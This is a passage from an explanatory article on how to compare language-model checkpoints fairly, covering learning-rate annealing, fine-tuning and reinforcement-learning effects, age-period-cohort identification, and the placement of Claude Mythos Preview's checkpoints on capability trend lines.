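The toy model from the previous section helps explain their argument. Its loss is ½hw², where a larger h means a sharper valley. Without noise, each training step multiplies the weight w by (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther from it than before. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharp valleys. Annealing lowers the learning rate and lets the weights settle in one, where the changes made by later fine-tuning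 raise the loss more than they would in a flatter valley.

Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in the saved checkpoints of five models and found that it increased during training. In two of the models, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining, and sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Starting at exactly that point, checkpoints of one of the two, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, also lost more of their general ability during fine-tuning. The evidence is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues note that it is correlational, and most of their experiments used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

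The falling learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the controlled experiment, Springer and colleagues annealed the learning rate to zero for every model, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. EvoLM provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Its 1-billion-parameter models all completed their schedules, and after reinforcement learning their pass@16 on subjects other than mathematics was 65.3% with 80 billion pretraining tokens, 64.9% with 160 billion and 62.6% with 320 billion. Single-answer accuracy didn't fall over the same range (27.5%, 28.2% and 28.3%), so here too the apparent harm depends on the metric.

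Rofin and colleagues' finding complicates the advice to anneal a branch before comparing checkpoints, because an annealed branch may lose more general ability during fine-tuning than the raw checkpoint it came from. In EvoLM, however, the finished models beat the mid-run checkpoints on mathematics after identical fine-tuning. The results are compatible because a model that starts higher can lose more and still finish ahead. The safest comparison reports scores both before and after fine-tuning.

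#### Improvement that appears only after fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze also fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B, but on single tasks with 6,000 training examples each. On some tasks, such as choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, scores rose during pretraining and fine-tuning added nothing. On others, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, scores stayed flat throughout pretraining, and fine-tuning raised them substantially at every checkpoint.

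Even in the second group, later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning. The extra pretraining had improved the model in ways its scores didn't yet show, so a tester who compared only the checkpoints before fine-tuning would have concluded that training had stalled. The benefit levelled off late in the run, and Sun and Dredze suggest that stopping pretraining early would not have hurt the fine-tuned model. They did not repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are uncertain.

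These results don't contradict the claim of catastrophic overtraining, because the two studies used different fine-tuning data and settings. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a result between the two. After the same fine-tuning on conversations, checkpoints from late in pretraining won nearly 50% of comparisons against the final one, so they were about equally good at chatting. But the longer a model had pretrained, the more its behaviour depended on the fine-tuning data. Together, the studies suggest that the last part of a very long pretraining run brings a small model little or no gain, with a real risk of a small loss.

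### Predicting later performance

If raw scores can hide improvement, a developer might look for other measurements that predict how good a checkpoint will become. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss predicted a model's performance after extensive reinforcement learning better than its performance just before. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster per unit of reinforcement learning. Some of this analysis used models with only 20 million parameters. EvoLM found that pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens had little benefit for reinforcement learning, so the relationship probably holds only until pretraining reaches diminishing returns.

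#### Scores before reinforcement learning

Developers commonly fine-tune several candidates and start reinforcement learning from the one with the highest score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B, the score after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning (R² = 0.43). If both scores followed a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates would stay ahead about 73% of the time.

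Longer fine-tuning was one reason for the mismatch. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, scores after fine-tuning kept improving up to 4 epochs, but the final score stopped improving after 2. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuning raised the initial score well above the base model's but lowered the final score. Training on short worked solutions produced quick early gains but a worse final model.

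Kang and colleagues found that loss on worked solutions held out of training and pass@k with a large k were better predictors. A rising loss on held-out solutions shows that the model is memorizing its training examples. Pass@k is useful because reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Using these measures raised R² by up to 0.5.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case where pass@k also fails. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 1 to 5.8 epochs, then gave each checkpoint the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning, repeating everything with three seeds. Before reinforcement learning, every checkpoint had a pass@64 between 90% and 93%. With longer fine-tuning, the single-answer score rose from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 reached during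 reinforcement learning fell from 80.6% to 48.1%.

Their explanation concerns how the training algorithm learns. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group. If all eight fail, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of p, the chance that all eight fail is

(1 − p)⁸

which is one half when p is 8.3%. In the run that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, the most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint had a success rate of 8.5% after 50 steps and 2% after 200, when about 85% of groups would consist entirely of failures. They link this to low entropy, meaning that long fine-tuning had left the model giving nearly the same answer every time.

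The mechanism better explains why the model could not recover than why it began to decline, because the success rate had already fallen by about half before most groups became useless. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A more thorough evaluation, with 128 attempts per problem, measured pass@10 after reinforcement learning at 59.7% for the lightly fine-tuned checkpoint and 55.3% for the heavily fine-tuned one. Both evaluations used only 40 problems, but the heavily fine-tuned checkpoint came last by either measure.

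The checkpoints of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model kept the same order after reinforcement learning and finished close together. Their success rates beforehand were 35% to 41%, so groups with eight failures were rare. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is therefore safer when the model already solves a fair share of the training problems.

#### Extending a partial curve

Another approach is to watch the start of a reinforcement learning run and extend the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate, measured every 100 steps on 1,000 unseen problems with 16 attempts each. The curve can be written as

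score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where C is the computation spent so far, R₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the score saturates, M is the computation needed for half the gain, and B controls the steepness.

A is hard to estimate before the curve begins to flatten. Suppose R₀ is 40, A is 80, M is 10 units of computation and B is 1. At 10 units, the score is 60, and the curve around that point looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation. Extending that line gives 83 at 100 units, while the true curve reaches 76. At 1,000 units, the line gives an impossible 106, while the true curve is just under 80.

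Real runs show the same problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to the same runs. The two matched the data equally well over the fitted range but diverged beyond it, and which one forecast better varied by run and benchmark. An average over five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual curves, so a good fit to the average is weak evidence of a good fit on any one benchmark. The slopes also differed between runs. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one run gained 9.5 points per unit of log computation and another gained 5.7, so one model's slope can't be used to forecast another's scores.

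*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives a more optimistic result. Curves fitted to the first 30% of training steps closely matched the rest, but this is a fairly short extrapolation because the full run uses only about 3.3 times as much computation as the first 30%. A curve fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters also matched a 72-billion-parameter model, after the researchers adjusted two values for that model.

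A smooth curve of this kind would not have predicted the sudden collapse in EvoLM, or the fall in pass@10 that Aphale and Liu saw in one run, from 53% at step 50 to 18% at step 200. If the score has shown no sign of falling, a partial curve can reasonably be used to forecast the same run to a few times as many steps as the curve covers.

### The dispute over whether ChatGPT got worse

Outsiders comparing closed models usually can't see this training, and they may mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. The best-known example is the reaction to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composites fell from 84% to 51%. It also made more formatting mistakes in code and answered fewer sensitive questions.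 Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

But GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the prime-number questions over the same period, and GPT-4 improved on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4's drop on the prime-number questions was also far too large to be explained by random variation in the answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave different answers to repeated questions 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

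Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not in capability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March model called nearly every number prime and the June model called nearly every number composite. On a list of primes, the first habit gives a nearly perfect score and the second a score near zero, though neither requires any skill at arithmetic. They made a similar point about code. The June model often added formatting around its programs, which stopped them from running directly even if the code was correct.

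The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that included composite numbers. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a list split evenly between primes and composites, so a fixed habit could still explain the June result, but the March score is too high for that. Chen and colleagues traced much of the change to GPT-4 following instructions less closely, including a request to reason step by step before answering. That is a change in behaviour, but it can lower accuracy on any task that benefits from reasoning.

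Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study didn't demonstrate a loss of capability, but it couldn't rule one out either. Showing that the June model kept its skill would have required getting the best performance from each version, for example by trying several prompts. Whether the model had lost capability or only changed its behavior made little practical difference to a company whose software depended on the March model's habits.

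The same issue affects newer models. The 2026 study of disposition drift cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, which the provider could redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. Testers who want to attribute a change to training should use a dated version where the provider offers one.

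### Fine-tuning both models on the same data

If two checkpoints differ in how well they know a test's format or type of task, a tester can train both on that kind of task before comparing them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data, excluding the test questions, before running the test. After this fine-tuning, the advantage of newer open models over older ones with similar pretraining computation largely disappeared on MMLU and GSM8K. Much of the apparent progress had come from newer models having had more practice at those kinds of question. In the o3 case, training both versions on the same public ARC tasks before testing would have removed one of the differences between them.

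Fine-tuning on the same data can damage one checkpoint more than another, especially at a high learning rate, as catastrophic overtraining shows. The tester should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each model on held-out questions and repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds. Repeats matter most when the models are close, as with the 12 nearly identical models, where fine-tuning changed the order of half of all pairs.

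The adjustment makes two models comparable on the subject of the fine-tuning data, but it can also distort their scores elsewhere. In Sun and Dredze's experiments, models that had learned to classify text lost an average of 61% of their performance on tasks that required writing text. A model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning could similarly stop doing so if the fine-tuning data contains only short answers, and the comparison would then understate its ability.

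Giving two checkpoints the same fine-tuning doesn't remove schedule bias, as the mid-run EvoLM checkpoints showed. It also doesn't make up for reinforcement learning that only one of them has had. To compare such models, both need the same reinforcement learning, which takes much more compute and, as Aphale and Liu's results show, may favor the checkpoint that looked weaker at the start.

Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders fine-tune their newest systems and almost never provide earlier checkpoints. Evaluators usually put the same worked examples in each model's prompt instead. This can teach the answer format without changing the weights, but it may not show everything a model has learned. Sun and Dredze gave every raw checkpoint four worked examples, but on some tasks the benefit of extra pretraining still appeared only after fine-tuning.

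## Comparison designs that separate training stage from progress

Fine-tuning two checkpoints on the same data doesn't settle which checkpoints to compare. Fitting a regression, a formula that gives each factor its share of the score, doesn't remove that choice. A regression can't separate training stage from progress by itself, however many scores from different training runs it includes.

### The identification problem

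The obstacle is a piece of arithmetic that holds for every checkpoint:

capture date = run start + time in training

Time in training, start date and capture date can all affect a checkpoint's results. Time in training produces the stage effect. Models that start training later usually belong to a newer generation, with a better design and better data. The capture date matters if testers examine each checkpoint as soon as the developer saves it, because the date then determines which scaffolds, prompts and benchmark version they use.

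Social scientists have struggled with the same arithmetic problem for about 150 years. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) reviews attempts to explain changes in outcomes such as vocabulary by people's age, the year of the survey (the period) and their year of birth (the cohort). Age always equals period minus cohort, and after hundreds of articles researchers still disagree about how to analyse such data. For a model, time in training corresponds to age, capture date to period, and run start to cohort.

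Suppose each quantity has a steady effect per month. Let T be the number of months a run has been going, S the month it started, and D the month of capture. Then

score = constant + αT + πD + γS

Since D = S + T, this is the same as

score = constant + (α + π)T + (γ + π)S

The scores determine the sums α + π and γ + π but not the three separate values, because adding any number to α and γ and subtracting it from π leaves every predicted score unchanged. *Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) gives a numerical example that applies directly. If α, π and γ all equal 1, a checkpoint captured in month 10 from a run that started in month 6 scores 4 + 10 + 6 = 20 points above the constant. It also scores 20 if π is 2 and the others are 0, in which case every gain comes from better testing. It scores 20 again if π is 0 and the others are 2, in which case better testing contributes nothing.

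Some ways of collecting scores hide the problem. If testers compare whatever checkpoint each developer has on a single day, the runs with more training are also the older runs, so the measured effect of training time is really α − γ. If α and γ are equal, training appears to do nothing. If testers instead follow a single run from month to month, they measure α + π, which counts any improvement in their own tools as an effect of training. Leaving the capture date out of the regression gives definite estimates only by assuming that π is zero.

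The problem affects only the straight-line part of each effect, so a bend or a jump can still be informative. If every run's score rises sharply when its learning rate starts to fall, at a different calendar date each time, the rise is an effect of training stage. A shift in all runs' scores in the month when a benchmark's maintainers correct its answer key comes from the date instead. Forecasts are also unaffected, because every way of dividing the combined trends among the effects predicts the same future score. Someone who only wants to predict the next checkpoint's score, with testers improving their tools at the usual pace, doesn't need to separate the effects.

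Fosse and Winship also recommend replacing a single estimate with a range based on explicit assumptions. Suppose α + π and γ + π both equal 2 points a month. If none of the three effects is negative, each must lie between 0 and 2 points a month. This assumption needs checking for AI models, because refusal training late in a run can lower a score and make α negative for a while.

### Retesting old models under current conditions

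Bell remarks that only an "ageing technology" or a time machine could change one of the three quantities while holding the other two constant. Researchers can't give today's survey to a 60-year-old as they were at 30, but they can do something close to that with a model. Its weights don't change in storage, so testers can run a checkpoint from month 10 in month 22 with that month's tools. The run start and the time in training stay the same, and only the test date changes.

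If the score rises by 6 points over those 12 months, π is 0.5 points a month. Since α + π and γ + π each equal 2, α and γ are 1.5 each. The original scores alone could not separate these three effects. A retest measures only changes in testing, though. If a developer adds newly available data to all its current runs in the same month, that is also an effect of the date, and retesting old weights won't detect it.

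METR (2026), a research organization that estimates time horizons, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January when it moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software. The new values generally fell within the margins of error of the old ones. The earlier series had covered 33 models, but some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

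Old and new scores also need the same statistical analysis. In March, METR (2026) described fixing a mistake in the statistical model it uses to calculate time horizons. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Suppose it leaves an old model's horizon at 60 minutes and cuts a new model's from 300 to 240. An analyst who compares the new model's uncorrected value with the old model's corrected one would conclude that the horizon had grown fivefold instead of fourfold.

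Retesting assumes that the old model can make good use of today's tools. Developers and testers build scaffolds around current models, so an older model may fail because it can't follow the scaffold's format. Testers can check for this by running both models in both the old scaffold and the new one. If the new model leads by 10 points in the old scaffold and by 25 in the new one, the extra 15 points come from how well the scaffold suits each model, and an analyst should report both gaps. Retesting also can't correct for test questions that have leaked into the newer model's training data, which the old model can't have learned if they were written after its training. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new questions after both models have finished training.

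The design takes few resources as long as the old model is available. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. That makes a retest possible in principle, though the commitment doesn't cover the intermediate checkpoints of a run. Outsiders also need access to the weights or to a service that runs them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. Testers who expect to need an old model as a baseline should run it and save its answer to every task before its retirement date.

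### Comparing early and finished versions

Retesting removes differences caused by the test date, but it doesn't separate the effects of training stage from those of model generation. An invented example, with all four scores measured under the same conditions, shows what can be learned from comparing different pairs.

| | Early checkpoint | Finished model | Gain from later training |
|---|---|---|---|
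| Old model | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| New model | 50 | 66 | 16 |

An outsider who compares the new model's early checkpoint with the old release finds a gap of −2. The new model is ahead when both models are at the same stage, by 10 for the early checkpoints and by 14 for the finished models.

#### Finished against finished

Comparing two finished models takes the fewest resources and is the usual way to measure a developer's pace. It assumes that "finished" means the same thing for both, but a developer who releases a model early and plans to keep training it has in effect released a checkpoint. The comparison also counts everything that changed between the models as part of the generation effect. If the new model was trained with four times the computation, some of the 14 points may come from the extra computation rather than from better methods.

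#### Same stage against same stage

Comparing early checkpoints of the old and new models requires the developer's cooperation or an open project that publishes its checkpoints. The comparison can show progress long before the new run ends, but only if the checkpoints are at the same stage. Equal time in training is a poor guide because a developer with more hardware processes more tokens per day. Within pretraining, equal token counts work if the developer also trains a copy of each checkpoint further while lowering the learning rate. After pretraining, both models need the same post-training steps.

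A comparison at an early stage can also miss a difference that appears later. On some tests, models score no better than chance until they have trained for a long time. Two early checkpoints would tie on such a test even if one model would later do far better, so the comparison should use a test on which both already score above chance.

#### Projecting the finished score

Adding the old model's gain to the new model's early score predicts 50 + 12 = 62 for the finished model. It actually scores 66, so the projection is 4 points too low. In general,

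projection error = (new finished − old finished) − (new early − old early)

which here is 14 − 10. The projection assumes that the gap between the generations stays the same throughout training, and the error is the amount by which it changed. Most age-period-cohort models make a similar assumption. According to Fosse and Winship, analysts have rarely allowed the effects to interact, and each interaction makes the identification problem worse.

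A range reflects the uncertainty in the projection better than a single number does. If the new model's gain from later training could plausibly be anywhere between half and twice the old model's, it will finish between 56 and 74, which is 4 to 22 points ahead of the old release. This range contains the true gap of 14 and shows that the −2 is misleading. Its width depends on how much post-training is judged to have changed between the models, which can't be determined from scores alone.

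The projection error is noisier than the individual scores because it combines four of them. If each score came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the error would have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, so a 4-point error could easily be due to chance. Each set would need about 2,400 tasks for 4 points to equal two standard deviations. Giving all four versions the same tasks reduces the number required.

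#### Ceilings and log-odds

Adding points also goes wrong near the top of the scale. If the new model's early checkpoint scored 92 instead of 50, adding 12 would give an impossible 104. A better approach converts each score p, as a share of tasks solved, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds of success are the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. The old model's odds rose from 40/60 to 52/48, a factor of 1.625, which adds 0.49 to the log-odds. Applying the same factor to a score of 92 raises the odds from 11.5 to 18.7 and gives 94.9. The same gain in log-odds adds fewer points as the score approaches 100, in this case 2.9 instead of 12.

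Using log-odds changes the original projection only from 62 to 61.9, because the two scales are nearly proportional for scores around 50. A ceiling therefore did not cause the 4-point error in the example. The new model gained more from its later training on either scale, with its odds rising by a factor of 1.94.

The conversion treats 100 as the highest possible score, but a benchmark with errors in 5% of its reference answers has a ceiling of about 95. The analyst should then convert the score as a share of that ceiling, and the same factor raises 92 only to 93.1. Multiple-choice tests need a similar adjustment at the bottom, where guessing earns points. Log-odds also magnify noise near the ceiling. On a 100-task test, going from 97 to 98 correct answers raises the log-odds by 0.42, about ten times as much as going from 50 to 51.

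### Equal compute

A developer can separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation by training both recipes (the design, data and training settings) with the same amount of computation.

The EvoLM models show how much the result of a comparison can depend on what the analyst holds equal. Qi and colleagues compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Pretraining the small model on 320 billion tokens took the same computation as pretraining the large one on 80 billion tokens, because the small model has a quarter of the parameters. The table gives mathematics scores, in percent, after identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

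| What is equal | Small model, one answer | Large model, one answer | Small model, pass@16 | Large model, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining computation (320 billion and 80 billion tokens) | 20.1 | 15.7 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| Tokens (80 billion each) | 18.0 | 15.7 | 45.4 | 43.0 |
| Tokens (160 billion each) | 17.5 | 27.8 | 45.1 | 58.4 |

The small model performs better at equal computation, but the large one performs much better when each is trained on 160 billion tokens. Both comparisons are fair. A developer with a fixed budget at this scale should train the small model, while one with more computation than text should choose the large one. Each entry comes from one pretraining run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

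The "equal" computation is also only roughly equal. Every model in the table was pretrained on a further 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, which took four times as much computation for the large model as for the small one. With those tokens included, the large model in the first row used about 40% more computation than the small one and still performed worse. The same issue arises on a larger scale when comparing real model generations, because reinforcement learning can take a substantial share of the computing budget and analysts have to decide whether to count it.

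An equal-compute comparison is expensive because the developer has to train the new recipe again at the old model's budget, or the old recipe at the new budget, and should repeat the runs with several seeds. It is cheaper to take a checkpoint from the point where the new run had used the old model's total computation, but this brings back the schedule bias unless the developer anneals a branch that ends there. The comparison also doesn't measure overall progress. If a developer's main advance was finding a way to train on ten times as much computation, the comparison leaves that advance out.

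### Equal pretraining loss

Another approach compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text, regardless of how much training they have had. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that this loss describes a model's state of learning better than its size or its number of training tokens. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and essentially the same design, and tested them on 12 tasks.

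Du and colleagues took checkpoints of 1.5-, 6- and 32-billion-parameter models about every 43 billion tokens during training and plotted each checkpoint's score against its loss. The checkpoints from all three models fell on the same curve. Another 28 smaller models, each with a learning-rate schedule matched to its own training length, gave the same result, although the tasks that require the most knowledge or reasoning were too hard for them. On four tasks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the three larger models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

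To match by loss, an analyst compares the scores of the new model's early checkpoint with the old model's scores at the same loss. This removes differences in size and token count without having to define "the same stage," but it also removes part of the progress. If the new model reaches a loss of 2.0 with a quarter of the computation the old model needed, and both score the same at that loss, the comparison shows no improvement even though the new recipe is four times as efficient. Matching by loss can show whether a new model has gained abilities beyond what better prediction would explain, but not how quickly developers are lowering the loss.

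The losses themselves need to be comparable. Du and colleagues warn that the tokenizer and the training text both affect the value. Longer tokens are harder to predict one by one, so a per-token loss can look worse for a model that predicts the same text equally well. Converting to bits per byte corrects for this:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

With a per-token loss of 2.0 nats, a model whose tokens average 4 bytes has a loss of 0.72 bits per byte, and one whose tokens average 4.5 bytes has 0.64. The comparison should also use the same held-out text for both models.

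#### Models trained on different data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested how far the relation extends on over 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and varied one ingredient of training at a time. Model size, context length and the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, had little or no effect on the curve. The tokenizer had a minor effect. Even replacing a transformer, the standard design for language models, with Mamba, a very different design, moved the curve only slightly.

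Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents shifted it a little. Two models with the same loss should therefore perform about equally if they trained on the same data, but not necessarily otherwise. This seriously limits comparisons based on loss, because developers usually change their data between generations, and an analyst would want to count better data as progress. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured performance by the loss on correct answers, which can differ from the share of questions a model gets right.

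#### Equal loss before fine-tuning

Du and colleagues tested models by prompting them, without fine-tuning, and later work suggests that the relation between pretraining loss and performance weakens after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss did worse. *Nexus* (2026) reports that the Nexus training method gives nearly the same pretraining loss as its baseline but better results on later tasks. This gain is hard to reconcile with the finding that optimizer settings matter little, though a method's developers have good reason to look for conditions in which it does better.

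The largest effect comes from an artificial experiment. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The pretraining text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave a city's coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the final test mixed the two groups.

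The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized well, about what a random choice would give. Accuracy on questions like those in the fine-tuning data was also a poor guide to generalization, because most models answered these correctly whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds changed the results much less than repeating the pretraining.

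Yang and Park traced the difference to each model's internal map of the cities. When they trained a poor model to copy a good one's internal map, its accuracy on mixed questions rose from about 7% to 28%, while training it to copy the good model's answers had no effect. Small open language models gave a similar result. The sevenfold range is probably wider than it would be for a large model trained on varied text, since 216 of the 278 models scored no better than the experiment's threshold for chance and only three reached 40%. Still, two checkpoints with equal loss can perform differently after fine-tuning.

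Matching by loss is therefore most useful within one open project, for models that share their data and are evaluated without fine-tuning. Outsiders can rarely use it for closed models because they seldom see those models' token probabilities.

### Overlaying whole learning curves

Each of these designs picks one point from each model's training, and that choice can determine the result. Plotting both models' scores at many checkpoints avoids this problem. In the EvoLM table, for example, the large model scores slightly below the small one at 80 billion tokens but far above it at 160 billion, so a comparison at only one of those points would give the wrong ranking for the other.

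The curves can be plotted against tokens, computation or loss, and this choice determines which comparisons they allow. When they are plotted against computation, the vertical distance between them is the gain in score at equal computation, and the horizontal distance is the computation the new recipe saves in reaching a given score. If the old model reaches 50 after 8 units of computation and the new one after 2, the new recipe is four times as efficient at that score. This ratio is often more useful than a gap in points because it doesn't shrink as both models approach a ceiling. It may differ between score levels, so the analyst should report it for several.

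Curves also show bends and jumps, which can be estimated despite the identification problem. If both models' scores rise sharply when learning-rate decay begins, the analyst can align the curves at that point, even if one run took twice as long to reach it.

Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss can generally be estimated from a partial training curve, but reliable estimates required up to 30% of the full run. That is a lot of compute for a developer who wants to compare recipes without training each model fully. The finding is also about loss, and the score on a particular skill may not change as smoothly.

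The method assumes that checkpoints are comparable both within and between curves. In pretraining, this means using similar learning-rate schedules or annealed branches. The method also requires many evaluations. Testing 20 checkpoints of each of two models takes 40 full benchmark runs, which is practical for multiple-choice questions but not for tasks that take a model hours.

### Checking whether a model is slower or different

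Learning curves, unlike a single pair of scores, can also show whether two models behave differently because one is at an earlier point on the same path or because they are on different paths that never converge.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. One task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but some relied on a shortcut, treating questions that share the same words as equivalent. This shortcut fails on pairs like "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris".

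Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by averaging the weights of each pair in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each blend. Some pairs could be blended without the loss rising, while others had a barrier of higher loss between them. The copies fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each and high barriers between them. Those that used the shortcut were mostly in one cluster.

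Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers, explains in the 2023 Gradient essay *Interpretability Creationism* that the cluster that used the shortcut might have been an early stage of fine-tuning that every copy would eventually leave. In that case, the researchers would have found only that some runs were slower than others. Comparing finished copies could not rule this out.

The team settled the question by comparing several checkpoints of each copy. Copies near the edge of the shortcut cluster sometimes moved to the better cluster later in training, so some of them were just slower. Copies near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it, so for them more training made the difference larger. This holds for the length of fine-tuning the team studied, and a much longer run might still have moved some of them out of their cluster.

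The same check works on scores when the weights can't be blended, as with models of different designs, but it requires results for each type of task rather than one total. Suppose a finished old model solves 70% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, and an early checkpoint of a new model solves 50% and 2%. If the old model's checkpoints passed through roughly 50% and 2%, the new model may just be at an earlier stage of training. But suppose the new checkpoint solves 50% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. With equal numbers of each, both models average 40%. If the old model never came near that combination during training, training stage alone doesn't explain the difference, and an analyst should report the two task types separately instead of correcting the total for training stage.

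Following the new model through later checkpoints is a stronger test than looking back at the old model. If the new model is only slower, it should reach the old model's pattern of results later in training. If its next few checkpoints move away from that pattern, as the copies near the centre of the clusters did, slower training can't fully explain the difference. Saphra recommends checking several points both early and late in training, since a pattern found in one checkpoint may disappear in the next.

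### Choosing a design by access

Most readers can't choose freely among these designs, because the choice depends on which versions they can run.

| What the reader has | Design to use | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores only | Finished against finished, if the records list the same settings | How far released products have advanced | The unlisted settings made little difference |
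| The new release, after the old one's retirement | Run the new model under the old model's documented conditions | Progress on the old test | The old record is complete, and the test questions did not leak into the new model's training data |
| Both releases | Retest both today, in the old scaffold and the new one | Progress without the effect of the test date | At least one of the scaffolds suits both models |
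| An early checkpoint of the new model and the old release | Early against finished, plus a stated range for the remaining gain | What the checkpoint can do now, and a range for the finished gap | The new model's remaining gain falls inside the range |
| Open weights with saved checkpoints | Overlaid curves and the slower-or-different check; equal loss if both models trained on the same data | Whether the gap grows, shrinks or changes sign during training | The learning-rate schedules are similar |
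| Weights, training data and computing power | Annealed branches at the same stage; equal-compute runs with several seeds | Separate estimates for stage, budget and methods | Results from affordable runs hold for the full-size model |

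## Placing an early version on a trend line: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Readers who have only published scores often compare a new model with a trend line through its predecessors instead of with one older model. This uses more data, but they still have to decide which version represents the new model and what date to give it. Those choices matter for Claude Mythos Preview because testers published results for two of its checkpoints under that one name.

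### Which checkpoint each tester had

Anthropic's staff began using the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. METR tested an early version in March and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has listed the model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" since May 8.

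On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In its first report on the model, published later that month, AISI found that it completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI called the model Claude Mythos Preview, so readers had no reason to think that partners were using a different version.

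In May, AISI wrote that it had received a newer checkpoint, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The earlier Mythos checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had each completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

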